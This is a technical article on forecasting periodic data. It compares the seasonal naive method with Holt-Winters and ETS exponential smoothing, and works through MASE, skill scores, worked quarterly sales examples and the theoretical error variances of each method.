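# Seasonal naive forecasting compared with exponential smoothing on periodic data

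## How the seasonal naive method works and how forecasts are scored

Seasonal naive forecasting and exponential smoothing both predict the next values of a time series, which is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals. Forecasters use them on periodic data, where a pattern repeats at a fixed interval, such as toy sales that peak every December or library visits that peak every Saturday. The seasonal naive method copies the last cycle forward, so the forecast for next January is last January's value. Exponential smoothing, whose best-known seasonal form is the Holt-Winters method, keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern and updates them with every observation. Copying takes almost no effort, so forecasters need to know how much accuracy the extra work of smoothing adds, and on what kind of data.

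The seasonal period, m, is the number of observations in one cycle. Monthly data with a yearly pattern have m = 12, quarterly data m = 4, and daily data with a weekly pattern m = 7. Forecasters usually divide a periodic series into a level (the current typical value), a trend (the steady rate of change), a seasonal component (the repeating departures from the level within a cycle) and noise (the remainder). The amount by which December sales exceed those of a typical month, for example, is part of the seasonal component. A forecast starts from the last observation, at time T, and its horizon, h, is the number of steps ahead.

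### The rule and its simpler relatives

The seasonal naive forecast for h steps ahead is

ŷ(T+h) = y(T + h − m(k+1)),

where y is an observed value, the hat marks a forecast, and k is the number of completed cycles in h − 1, that is, (h − 1)/m rounded down. In words: start at the date of interest and step back one whole cycle at a time until you land on a date with an observation. Suppose monthly data end in December 2025. March 2026 is three steps ahead, so k = 0 and the forecast is the value for March 2025. March 2027 is fifteen steps ahead, so k = 1, the rule steps back 24 months, and the forecast is again the value for March 2025. However far ahead the forecast runs, it repeats the same final year.

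Comparing the seasonal naive method with two simpler ones helps show what it does. The plain naive forecast repeats the last observation at every horizon, and the historical mean forecasts the average of all past values. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, describes how both go wrong on seasonal data. The plain naive forecast always lags behind the seasonal movement. The historical mean averages that movement away as noise, so its forecasts are too low in the high season and too high in the low season.

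Each of the three methods is the best possible forecast for some process. The historical mean is best when values scatter at random around a fixed level, and the plain naive forecast is best for a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus noise. Seasonal naive is best for a seasonal random walk, which O'Hara-Wild, Hyndman and Wang (2026) write in *fable*, the manual of a forecasting package for R, as Y(t) = Y(t−m) + Z(t), where the Z(t) are independent, normally distributed errors. Real series seldom behave exactly like this. One risk is that the method copies a freak value from the last cycle into the forecast. For example, a strike in one December depresses the forecast for every December after it.

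A plainer weakness is that the rule makes no allowance for growth. The version with drift repairs this by adding the average change per cycle, c, once for every cycle the rule steps back:

ŷ(T+h) = y(T + h − m(k+1)) + (k+1)c,

c = the average of y(t) − y(t−m) over t = m+1, …, T.

When you add up those differences, most terms cancel, leaving the sum of the last m observations minus the sum of the first m. So c depends only on the first and last cycles in the data, and an odd year at either end will distort it. The non-seasonal drift method also depends only on the ends of the data. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out in *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, that it amounts to drawing a straight line from the first observation to the last. In the *fable* package, the seasonal version needs a lag equal to the cycle length and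 a drift term.

### A worked example

A model with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still forecast badly, so forecasters test a method on data that played no part in producing its forecasts. They use the earlier part of a series, the training data, to produce forecasts and compare them with the later part, the held-out data. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from the same textbook, puts the usual held-out share at about 20% of the sample and recommends that it be at least as long as the longest horizon of interest.

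Take three years of invented quarterly sales as training data and a fourth year as held-out data.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 120 | 150 | 90 |
| Year 2 | 84 | 124 | 158 | 94 |
| Year 3 | 90 | 131 | 163 | 101 |
| Year 4 (held out) | 95 | 138 | 170 | 107 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 90 | 131 | 163 | 101 |
| Seasonal naive with drift | 95.6 | 136.6 | 168.6 | 106.6 |

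Seasonal naive repeats the year 3 values and falls short by 5, 7, 7 and 6 in the four quarters. The mean absolute error, which is the average size of these errors ignoring their sign, is 6.25. The plain naive forecast repeats the fourth-quarter value of 101 all year and has a mean absolute error of 29.5, nearly all of it from the second and third quarters. Forecasting the historical mean, 115.4, does slightly better than plain naive, with an error of 26.5. Most of the predictable variation in this series is therefore seasonal, and repeating the last cycle captures it.

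Nearly all of the remaining error comes from growth. The eight year-on-year changes in the training data are 4, 4, 8 and 4, then 6, 7, 5 and 7, which average 5.625. The drift version adds that average to each forecast, which cuts the mean absolute error to 0.94. It does especially well here because these sales grow steadily with hardly any noise. If year 4 had repeated year 3, seasonal naive would have been exactly right and the drift version would have missed every quarter by 5.625.

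### MASE

A mean absolute error of 6.25 means little without knowing the size and units of the series, and it is no use for averaging over a thousand series with different units. Percentage errors are the traditional way out, but they become infinite or undefined when the actual value is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed the trouble on three ordinary series, among them Walt Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of an industrial lubricant, both of which contain exact zeros. Of all the measures they tabulated, only their own proposal gave usable numbers on all three. This was the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which divides the forecast error by the average error that a naive rule made on the training data. For seasonal data the naive rule is normally seasonal naive:

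MASE = (mean absolute error on the held-out data) / Q,

Q = the average of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over t = m+1, …, T.

In the example Q is 5.625, so seasonal naive has a MASE of 6.25/5.625 = 1.11. The drift version scores 0.17, the historical mean 4.71 and the plain naive forecast 5.24. (Q and the drift c coincide here only because sales rose in every quarter. When some changes are negative they partly cancel in c but not in Q.)

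MASE values from two studies are comparable only if they use the same kind of denominator, and not every published MASE uses the seasonal one. Hyndman and Koehler themselves scaled a large collection of competition series by the one-step error of the plain naive rule. In the quarterly example, that denominator would be 37.5, the average jump from one quarter to the next, and seasonal naive's score would drop from 1.11 to 0.17 for the same forecasts.

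MASE also runs into trouble when a series repeats itself exactly throughout the training data, because its denominator, Q, is then zero. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats MASE as undefined in that case. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which keeps the score defined but can make it enormous even when the forecast error is small. Most series do not have this problem. In MASE's favour, Franses (2015) showed in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that it fits the standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, unlike several rival measures.

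Seasonal naive has a MASE of 1 on the training data by definition, because its average error there is Q. On held-out data its MASE can be above or below 1, because the numerator comes from new observations. A method that scores 1 on held-out data has therefore not necessarily done as well as seasonal naive. In the example, sales rose by an average of 5 from year 1 to year 2, then by 6.25 in both year 3 and the held-out year. The denominator averages the two training increases, so seasonal naive scores above 1. In the textbook's forecast of Australian quarterly beer production, with training data from 1992 to 2007, seasonal naive has a MASE of 0.94.

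Long horizons also affect the score, because the denominator always measures changes over one cycle, while forecasts more than one cycle ahead use values from two or more cycles before the date being forecast. If a series rises by the same amount every year, seasonal naive scores 1 in the first year ahead and 2 in the second.

In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) sorted 47,992 monthly series from the M4 competition, a large public forecasting contest, into ten groups by how strongly each value in the training data depended on the value h months earlier. Over forecasts of up to 18 months, seasonal naive's median MASE was 0.839 in the group with the weakest dependence and 1.235 in the group with the strongest. The low figure is partly due to Catt scoring single months and taking medians, since the median absolute error is only about 85%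 of the mean when errors are bell-shaped. Catt argues that the high figure arises because strongly seasonal series have small year-on-year changes in training, and dividing by a small number inflates the score.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same denominator divides the errors of the exponential smoothing models in Catt's study, and their median MASE fell across the groups from 0.741 to 0.531. Growth is probably part of the reason. Catt notes that the measure of dependence partly reflects trend, and a series that grows by a fixed percentage increases by more in its latest years than in its average training year, as the sales in the example do.

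### Relative error and the skill score

Comparing a method with seasonal naive requires running both on the same held-out data. The relative error is the method's error divided by seasonal naive's error, so a value below 1 means the method is better and a value above 1 means it is worse. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) and *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial data, both compute it from MASE values. For one series and one forecast period, this gives the same ratio as using mean absolute errors, because the denominator Q cancels. In the quarterly example, the relative error is 0.94/6.25 = 0.15 for the drift version and 4.72 for the plain naive forecast.

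The skill score turns this ratio into a percentage reduction:

skill score = 100% × (1 − relative error).

The drift version's skill score is 85%, meaning its error is 85% lower than seasonal naive's. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one as accurate as seasonal naive scores 0%. Less accurate forecasts have negative scores, with no lower limit. The plain naive forecast scores −372%.

A benchmark combines results from many tasks into one score, which depends on how the results are averaged. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, calculates its skill score by subtracting the geometric mean of the relative errors from 1. If a method halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, so the skill score is zero. An ordinary average would be 1.25, making the method look worse than the baseline.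 It would still be 1.25 if the two methods swapped roles, so each would look worse than the other. *fev-bench* also limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one unusual task cannot dominate the result. The better of two large pretrained models in *$t_0$* (2026) has a skill score of 46.7% on these tasks, which means it removes a little under half of seasonal naive's error.

A skill score depends on its baseline, which is not always seasonal naive. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) measures skill against the plain naive forecast. Against that baseline, seasonal naive would have a skill score of 79% on the quarterly example, so a method that only matched it would look impressive. Naive2, the usual reference in the M competitions, differs from both.

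### Why a rule that estimates nothing makes a good baseline

Seasonal naive has no parameters to fit, as O'Hara-Wild and colleagues note in their manual, although the drift version has one, c. The basic version therefore cannot overfit, and two people with the same data and the same m will produce the same forecasts. A method that can learn from the whole history but still forecasts worse than a copy of the last cycle has made poor use of the earlier data. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook concludes that such a method is not worth considering. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on the plain naive one.

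The forecaster only has to choose m. When m = 1, the number of completed cycles k equals h − 1, so the formula reduces to ŷ(T+h) = y(T), which is the plain naive forecast. Readers can easily overlook this choice in published results. *IND-Eval* sets m = 1 for many of its tasks, including daily electricity data, so its "seasonal naive" baseline repeats the last observed value on those tasks. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* uses m = 7 for daily data, so its baseline repeats the last week. Electricity use usually has a weekly pattern, so the baseline with m = 1 is probably easier to beat. Even with the m = 1 tasks included, the plain naive forecast's error averages 1.217 times that of seasonal naive across the nine data sources of *IND-Eval*.

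## How exponential smoothing handles a seasonal pattern

The seasonal naive forecast for next January uses a single observation. Exponential smoothing uses the whole history, gives recent values the most weight, and updates its estimates with each new observation. Its seasonal version extends a simpler method designed for series without trend or seasonality.

### Level and trend

Simple exponential smoothing keeps one running number, the level ℓ. Each new observation moves it part of the way towards the new value:

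ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + α[y(t) − ℓ(t−1)].

Simple exponential smoothing uses the current level as the forecast for every future date. Each new observation moves the level by a fraction α of the latest forecast error, where α is between 0 and 1. If the level is 100, the new value is 110 and α = 0.2, the level rises to 102. Repeated updates make the level a weighted average of all past values, in which the value i steps back has weight α(1−α)^i. With α = 0.2, the weights start at 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the ten latest observations account for 89% of the total weight.

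The level equals the last observation when α = 1, which gives the plain naive forecast, and stays at its starting value when α = 0. According to *Exponential smoothing*, a chapter of an online demand forecasting textbook, values up to about 0.2 usually suit product demand, which tends to have a fairly stable level. Stock prices behave more like a random walk and need a higher α.

Gardner's (2005) research review, *Exponential smoothing*, traces the method to Robert G. Brown, who devised a version in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy. During the 1950s the Navy adopted it to forecast demand for spare parts, because it needed less stored data than a moving average. Charles Holt independently developed a version with a trend and a seasonal pattern in a 1957 memorandum, and Winters tested Holt's methods on real data in 1960.

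Simple smoothing lags behind a series that keeps growing. Holt's method therefore adds a running estimate of the trend, b:

ℓ(t) = αy(t) + (1−α)[ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1)],

b(t) = β[ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)] + (1−β)b(t−1),

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + h·b(T).

The second parameter, β, controls how quickly the trend estimate follows recent changes in the level. The forecast is a straight line, which becomes absurd if it runs far enough, for example by putting a product's market share above 100%. Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend of 1985 shrinks each further step by a factor φ between 0 and 1, so that the forecast becomes

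ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)b(T),

and φ also multiplies b(t−1) in the two updating equations. With φ = 0.9 the forecast can never rise by more than nine times the current trend. Twenty years later Gardner still thought it hard to beat a damped trend on every series, whatever the series looked like.

### The Holt-Winters method

Holt-Winters adds one seasonal term, s, for each point in the cycle: twelve for monthly data, four for quarterly. *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, gives the additive form as

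ℓ(t) = α[y(t) − s(t−m)] + (1−α)[ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1)],

b(t) = β[ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)] + (1−β)b(t−1),

s(t) = γ[y(t) − ℓ(t−1) − b(t−1)] + (1−γ)s(t−m),

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + h·b(T) + s(T + h − m(k+1)),

where k is again the number of completed cycles in h − 1. The level equation now removes the season from each observation before averaging. The seasonal equation compares the observation with the level and trend, and moves that season's term part of the way towards the difference. In the forecast, the last term steps back through the seasonal estimates exactly as seasonal naive steps back through the observations.

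Exponential smoothing updates its components in proportion to the one-step forecast error, e(t). The level changes by αe(t) in addition to its usual trend step, the trend changes by αβe(t), and the seasonal term for that date changes by γe(t). Suppose there is no trend, α = 0.3, γ = 0.2, and December sales come in 10 above the forecast. The level rises by 3 and the December term by 2, so the January forecast rises by 3 and next December's by 5. The method treats the other 5 as noise. Seasonal naive would have added all 10 to next December's forecast and nothing to January's.

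In the multiplicative form, the seasonal terms are ratios. A December term of 1.2 means that December runs 20% above the level. NIST's *Triple Exponential Smoothing*, a page of an engineering statistics handbook, gives equations that become, in the present notation,

ℓ(t) = αy(t)/s(t−m) + (1−α)[ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1)],

s(t) = γy(t)/ℓ(t) + (1−γ)s(t−m),

ŷ(T+h) = [ℓ(T) + h·b(T)] × s(T + h − m(k+1)),

with the same trend equation as before. Forecasters use the additive form when the seasonal swings stay about the same size, and the multiplicative form when they grow with the level. If sales double from 100 to 200 a month, an additive December excess of 20 stays at 20, while a multiplicative excess of 20% grows from 20 to 40.

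Parameter values from different programs are not always comparable. NIST uses β for the seasonal parameter and γ for the trend, and Gardner complains of an "appalling variety of notation" in the field. Some versions of the additive method also use a different seasonal equation, which compares the observation with the new level, ℓ(t), instead of the old level plus trend. The forecasts are identical if γ in the equations above equals (1−α) times the γ of the other version. This conversion explains why software often requires γ to be less than 1−α.

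### Seasonal naive as a limiting case

Take the additive model without a trend, and set α = 0 and γ = 1. The level stays at its starting value, ℓ(0), for ever. The seasonal equation reduces to s(t) = y(t) − ℓ(0), so each seasonal term is the latest observation for that season minus a constant. The forecast adds the constant back:

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(0) + y(T + h − m(k+1)) − ℓ(0) = y(T + h − m(k+1)).

This is the seasonal naive rule for any starting level. The multiplicative form gives the same result because dividing by the constant and then multiplying by it cancels out. If the model also has a fixed trend of c/m per step, the forecast becomes y(T + h − m(k+1)) + (k+1)c, which is seasonal naive with drift.

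At the other extreme, γ = 0 fixes the seasonal pattern at its starting values. For values between 0 and 1, with α still at 0, each season's forecast is a weighted average of past values from that season. With γ = 0.2, last January's value has a weight of 20% in the forecast for next January, the previous January's has 16%, and so on. An outlier therefore shifts the next forecast for that season by a fifth as much as it would with seasonal naive, but the forecasts take several years to adjust to a real change in the pattern.

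When α is above 0, observations from one season affect the forecasts for the others, which never happens with seasonal naive forecasting. If sales jump permanently in March, the seasonal naive forecasts for the following January and February are still too low because they copy values from before the jump.

Nixtla's guide to AutoETS, a Python program, lists the usual parameter limits as 0 < α < 1 and 0 < γ < 1−α. On a plot of γ against α, these limits form a triangle. The corner where α = 0 and γ = 1 corresponds to seasonal naive. Where α and γ are both 0, the forecast repeats the starting pattern. Where α = 1 and γ = 0, the forecast is the last observation with its seasonal effect removed and the target date's seasonal effect added. This resembles Naive2, but with an additive seasonal adjustment.

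### The quarterly example again

We can compare the corners with a point inside the triangle using the invented quarterly sales from the worked example. The additive model, without a trend, starts at a level of 110 with seasonal terms of −30, 10, 40 and −20, and uses α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. These starting values reproduce year 1 exactly, so the level and seasonal terms stay the same until the first quarter of year 2, when sales are 84 and the forecast was 80. The error of 4 raises the level to 111.2 and the first-quarter term to −29.2. By the end of year 3, the level is 119.2 and the seasonal terms are −28.1, 11.6, 42.2 and −19.5.

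| Forecast for year 4 | α | γ | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern, never updated | 0 | 0 | 80 | 120 | 150 | 90 | 17.5 |
| Seasonal naive | 0 | 1 | 90 | 131 | 163 | 101 | 6.25 |
| Last observation, fixed pattern | 1 | 0 | 91 | 131 | 161 | 101 | 6.50 |
| Smoothing, no trend | 0.3 | 0.2 | 91.0 | 130.7 | 161.3 | 99.7 | 6.79 |
| Smoothing, fixed trend | 0.3 | 0.2 | 96.5 | 136.8 | 167.9 | 106.6 | 1.32 |
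| Actual sales | | | 95 | 138 | 170 | 107 | |

Exponential smoothing without a trend does slightly worse than copying the previous year because sales are growing. All eight one-step errors in years 2 and 3 are positive, which means the model's forecasts were too low every time. Because the model averages in older, lower sales, its four forecasts for year 4 have a mean of 120.7, a little below the year 3 mean of 121.25 that seasonal naive repeats. Actual sales in year 4 averaged 127.5.

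Adding a trend to the smoothing model reduces the mean absolute error from 6.79 to 1.32. The last smoothing row keeps the same α and γ but lets the level rise by 1.4 each quarter, about one-fourth of the drift version's estimate of annual growth. Its starting level is 106.5 and its seasonal terms are −27.9, 10.7, 39.3 and −22.1, so that it also reproduces year 1 exactly. Smoothing is not necessarily better than seasonal naive just because it uses more data, since a smoothing model with no trend averages over out-of-date values when a series grows steadily.

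In the run without a trend, the seasonal terms summed to zero at the start and 6.1 at the end. Each observation updates only one term, so the sum drifts and some of the growth ends up in the seasonal pattern. Gardner reports that this does not harm the additive method's forecasts, because the errors in level and season cancel. Subtracting 1.5 from each term and adding 1.5 to the level makes the pattern sum to zero without changing the forecasts. Correcting only the seasonal terms would bias the forecasts.

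### ETS models and automatic selection

The updating equations produce a single forecast for each date, with no indication of how far off it might be. ETS models supply this by treating the one-step errors as random. The additive model without a trend, for example, becomes

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + s(t−m) + ε(t),

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + αε(t),

s(t) = s(t−m) + γε(t),

where the errors ε(t) are independent and normally distributed. With α = 0 and γ = 1 this is the seasonal random walk, the process for which seasonal naive is the best forecast.

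ETS stands for error, trend and seasonal. Each part can be additive (A) or multiplicative (M), and the trend and seasonal parts can also be absent (N). A damped additive trend is written Ad. Simple smoothing with additive errors is ETS(A,N,N), Holt's method is ETS(A,A,N), and additive Holt-Winters is ETS(A,A,A). With the same parameter values, additive and multiplicative errors give the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals.

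Because an ETS model assigns a probability to the data, a program can choose the parameters and starting values that make the observed series most probable. It can also compare different forms. Hyndman and Khandakar, in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe an automatic procedure of this kind for the forecast package in R, and AutoETS follows the same approach. The program fits every permitted form and keeps the one with the lowest AICc, a corrected version of Akaike's information criterion:

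AICc = −2 log L + 2p + 2p(p+1)/(T − p − 1).

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model, T is the number of observations, and p is the number of quantities the program estimates. The first term falls as the fit improves. The other two terms penalize complexity, and the last grows steeply when p is large compared with T.

The R version, Hyndman's *R/ets.R* (2024), fits models with two kinds of error (additive and multiplicative), three kinds of trend (none, additive and damped) and three kinds of seasonality (none, additive and multiplicative). It skips additive errors with multiplicative seasonality, which can be numerically unstable, so fifteen forms remain. If the data contain zeros or negative values, only the six fully additive forms remain.

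Half of the additive candidates have no seasonal component, and the penalty favours them on short series. In monthly data, ETS(A,N,A) has fifteen estimated quantities: α, γ, the starting level, eleven seasonal starting values (the twelfth follows because they sum to zero) and the error variance. ETS(A,N,N) has three. For additive errors, −2 log L is, apart from a constant, T times the logarithm of the sum of squared one-step errors, so the required improvement in fit can be calculated. With three years of monthly data, the penalty is 54 for the seasonal model and 6.75 for simple smoothing, so the seasonal model is chosen over simple smoothing only if it cuts the sum of squared errors by at least 73%. With ten years of data, a cut of 21% is enough. Automatic selection can therefore miss real but moderate seasonality in a short series and produce forecasts that ignore the time of year. Seasonal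 naive forecasting does not have to pass this test and needs only one complete cycle.

*R/ets.R* also drops the seasonal component, with a warning, whenever m is greater than 24. Hourly data with a daily cycle (m = 24) are just within the limit. Weekly data with a yearly cycle (m = 52) and half-hourly data with a daily cycle (m = 48) exceed it, so the program's "ETS" forecasts of such data have no seasonal pattern. The program's limits of 0.0001 and 0.9999 on α and γ matter much less. They prevent it from reaching the exact parameter values that reproduce the seasonal naive forecast, but it can get close enough that the difference is invisible.

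On real data the chosen values are often far from that corner. mlr-org's *mlr learners fcst.ets*, the documentation of another R package, includes an automatic fit to a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers. The fitted model is ETS(M,Ad,M) with α = 0.69 and γ = 0.0001, the lowest value allowed. The starting seasonal factors range from 0.80 in the quietest month to 1.21 in the busiest and hardly change afterwards. The level of the series changed quickly, while its seasonal pattern stayed nearly constant in percentage terms. The fit is therefore closer to the Naive2 corner than to seasonal naive.

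A wider choice of forms does not guarantee better forecasts. The textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing* describes a test by Petropoulos and colleagues on more than 50,000 series from the M competitions. Choosing among only eight of the thirty possible ETS forms, rather than all of them, reduced the MASE from 1.046 to 0.942 and took about a third of the computing time. None of the eight has an undamped trend, which fits Gardner's view of damping. But the smaller set also leaves out many unstable combinations, and the test does not separate the two effects.

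### Adjusting for season first

A second way to use smoothing on periodic data is to estimate the seasonal pattern, remove it, forecast what remains with a non-seasonal method, and put the pattern back. The M competitions used this approach heavily, so their "simple", "Holt" and "damped" smoothing entries are seasonal forecasts even though the methods have no seasonal equation. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), a comparison on competition data, describes Naive2 as a random walk with a seasonal adjustment.

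The program in *R/benchmarks.R*, adapted from the M4 competition's benchmark code, first tests for seasonality by calculating the autocorrelation at lag m, the correlation between the series and itself one cycle earlier. If the series is shorter than three cycles or the autocorrelation is too small, the program makes no adjustment. Otherwise it estimates a multiplicative pattern by classical decomposition, dividing each observation by a moving average centred on it and averaging the ratios for each season. It then divides the series by this pattern, forecasts the adjusted series, and multiplies the forecasts by the pattern. The pattern weights all years equally, so it behaves like a Holt-Winters pattern with γ = 0.

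Naive2 forecasts the adjusted series by repeating its last value. Simple, Holt and damped smoothing use their usual equations, and the competition's "Comb" benchmark averages the three. The "HoltWinters" label in *R/benchmarks.R* is likely to mislead, because the output is Holt's method on adjusted data, without the Holt-Winters seasonal equation.

The test matters a great deal for Naive2. In the quarterly example, the autocorrelation at lag four is 0.66, just short of the 0.68 needed to pass the test with only twelve observations. The program would therefore treat these plainly seasonal sales as non-seasonal, and Naive2 would reduce to the plain naive forecast, with an error of 29.5. If the forecaster overrides the test, Naive2 gives 94.2, 136.4, 171.0 and 101.0, with an error of 2.35, compared with 6.25 for seasonal naive. Naive2 does better because the last seasonally adjusted value includes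 the growth during year 3, while seasonal naive's forecasts for the first three quarters repeat values from before most of that growth.

Selection by AICc would instead choose a seasonal model for the same twelve numbers. To be chosen over a constant level, a seasonal model must cut the sum of squared errors by a factor of about 16, and even the hand-set model with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.2 cuts it by a factor of about 69. Whether a smoothing method includes a seasonal pattern can therefore depend as much on the software as on the data.

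The Theta method also works on the adjusted series. It fits a straight line through the data and then builds a second series that exaggerates the departures from the line, by taking twice each observation minus the line's value. The forecast is the average of two parts: the line extended forward, and a simple smoothing forecast of the second series. For a long series this works out as

ŷ(T+h) = ℓ(T) + (d/2)(h − 1 + 1/α),

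where ℓ(T) is the smoothed level of the adjusted data and d is the slope of the line. Theta is therefore simple smoothing plus a drift of half the fitted slope. Like a damped trend, it is a cautious way to project growth, although the drift never levels off. The final step multiplies the result by the seasonal pattern.

In their textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend a more flexible decomposition for the same purpose. *Forecasting with decomposition* uses STL, which estimates the trend and seasonal pattern by local regression and can let the seasonal pattern change slowly over time. They extend the seasonal component by repeating its last estimated year, which applies the seasonal naive rule to that component alone. Any non-seasonal method can forecast the rest of the series. In their example, on orders for electrical equipment, they use the plain naive forecast for this part, while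 the package's default is ETS. Some companies use this default for all their operational forecasts.

Such a forecast combines the two approaches, using smoothing to estimate the level and trend and seasonal naive to carry the pattern forward. The pattern is estimated from several years of data, so noise in the final year affects the forecast less than when seasonal naive copies the raw observations. However, the reported forecast ranges leave out uncertainty about the pattern. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos justify this by arguing that the pattern is usually much less uncertain than the seasonally adjusted series, an assumption that is weakest when the data contain few complete cycles.

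## What theory predicts about which method has the smaller error

For a few simple processes, you can calculate each method's expected error exactly. Mean squared error is convenient for this because the variances of independent errors add. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the data. When errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the mean absolute error is always about 80% of the RMSE, so the ratio of the two methods' RMSEs equals the ratio of their mean absolute errors, which is the relative error used in the skill score.

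### A fixed pattern with independent noise

Suppose each calendar month has the same underlying value every year, with no trend or change in level, and each observation adds independent noise of variance σ². The seasonal naive error is then the new observation's noise minus the copied observation's noise, so its variance is 2σ². Even a forecast that used the true monthly values would have an error variance of σ², so copying old noise accounts for half of the seasonal naive method's expected squared error.

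Averaging the same season over n past cycles reduces the variance of the old noise to σ²/n, for a total of

σ²(1 + 1/n).

With three years of data, the average has a mean squared error of 1.33σ², and the RMSE of seasonal naive is 22% higher than that of the average. With ten years it is 35% higher. The excess approaches √2 − 1, or about 41%, as the history grows, so no method can have a skill score above 29% on this process. These figures are the same at every horizon because error doesn't accumulate from one cycle to the next.

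Exponential smoothing with α = 0 weights past cycles geometrically instead of equally. After a long history, its error variance is 2σ²/(2−γ). With γ = 0.2 that is 1.11σ², the same as for a plain average of nine cycles.

When the seasonal pattern is weak, forecasting the historical mean for every month can be more accurate than seasonal naive. Let A be the variance of the true seasonal values around their overall mean. The historical mean ignores the pattern, so with a long history its error variance is σ² + A. Seasonal naive therefore beats it only if A is greater than the noise variance σ². Averaging n past Januaries to forecast the next one beats the historical mean as long as A exceeds σ²/n.

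### The seasonal random walk

In a seasonal random walk, each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus an independent shock of variance σ². The shocks are now permanent: an unusually good January raises the expected value of every later January. A forecast that reaches k + 1 cycles past the copied observation misses k + 1 shocks, so the seasonal naive error variance is

(k + 1)σ².

Those shocks all lie in the future and are independent of the data. No forecast based on past values can reduce the error they cause, so seasonal naive has the smallest possible mean squared error.

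When the seasonal pattern drifts, averaging past cycles increases the error because the older cycles lack the latest shocks. One cycle ahead, the average of the last n cycles has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n−1)(2n−1)/(6n)]. This is 1.25σ² for two cycles and 3.85σ² for ten, where the RMSE is almost double that of seasonal naive. Copying the last cycle when the pattern is fixed raises the RMSE by at most 41%, while averaging a drifting pattern can raise it without limit. *Forecasting Seasonal Time Series* (Ghysels, Osborn and Rodrigues, 2006) reviews the same confusion between fixed and drifting seasonality for a wider class of models.

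Taken literally, the seasonal random walk is an odd description of most periodic data. Pollock notes in *Seasonal Models and Seasonal Adjustment* that nothing limits the size of its cycles or fixes their timing, so the yearly peak in consumer spending could drift away from Christmas. Pollock defends such models for their forecasts rather than their realism. Over a year or two, the cycles may drift too little to matter.

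### The prediction interval

The variance formula also gives a range for each forecast. *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, gives a standard deviation for the seasonal naive error that leads to the 95% interval

ŷ(T+h) ± 1.96 σ̂ √(k+1),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the seasonal naive errors in the training data. For an 80% interval the multiplier is 1.28. With monthly data the interval has the same width for all of the first twelve months, becomes 41% wider in month 13 and is 73% wider than at the start from month 25. AutoGluon, a machine-learning toolkit, follows the textbook's method and assumes that the errors are normally distributed around zero.

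Growth violates that last assumption. In the invented quarterly sales, the year-on-year changes have a root mean square of 5.8, so the interval for the first quarter of year 4 runs from 78.6 to 101.4. It contains the actual value of 95, but most of its width comes from treating steady growth as random variation. The drift version subtracts the average change first, which leaves a standard deviation of 1.6 and an interval of 92.5 to 98.8, ignoring uncertainty about the drift. The corresponding intervals for the other three quarters also contain the actual sales.

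The formula is also valid only if the errors are uncorrelated, which they are not when the seasonal pattern is fixed. If noise pushes one January up, seasonal naive is likely to forecast too little for that January and too much for the next, so errors one cycle apart have a correlation of −0.5. The true error variance is 2σ² at every horizon, but the formula gives twice that in the second cycle and four times that in the fourth, which makes the fourth-cycle interval twice as wide as it should be.

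Bootstrapping builds the prediction interval by resampling past errors. It doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, but it still assumes that they are uncorrelated. Nixtla's *Conformal Seasonal Pool (CSP)* describes a method that Manokhin published in 2026. The method keeps the seasonal naive point forecast and builds the whole forecast range by drawing from the training history, without fitting any parameters.

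### A pattern that drifts under noise

Real seasonal patterns probably lie between a fixed pattern and a seasonal random walk. Suppose each season's true value changes every cycle by a random amount with variance qσ², and each observation adds temporary noise with variance σ². Then q is the ratio of permanent to temporary variance. At q = 0 the pattern is fixed, and as q grows the process approaches a seasonal random walk.

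The seasonal naive error contains one cycle of drift and two noise terms, so one cycle ahead its variance is

(q + 2)σ².

To find the best possible error, let pσ² be the variance of the forecaster's error about a season's true value just before the next observation arrives. Combining the old estimate with the observation reduces p to p/(p+1). The next cycle's drift then adds q. After many cycles the two effects balance, so p = q + p/(p+1), which gives

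p = [q + √(q² + 4q)]/2.

The forecast error also includes the noise in the new observation, for a total of

σ²(1 + p) = σ²[1 + (q + √(q² + 4q))/2].

*Martingale unobserved component models* (Shephard, 2013) gives the solution for a series without seasons. For such a series, Muth showed in 1960 that the optimal forecast is simple exponential smoothing with a weight of p/(p+1) on the latest observation. Pollock's lecture extends the argument to seasonal data by treating the twelve months as twelve separate series. The best forecast for a month is then a geometrically weighted average of its values in all past years, which the Holt-Winters equations produce when α = 0 and γ = p/(p+1).

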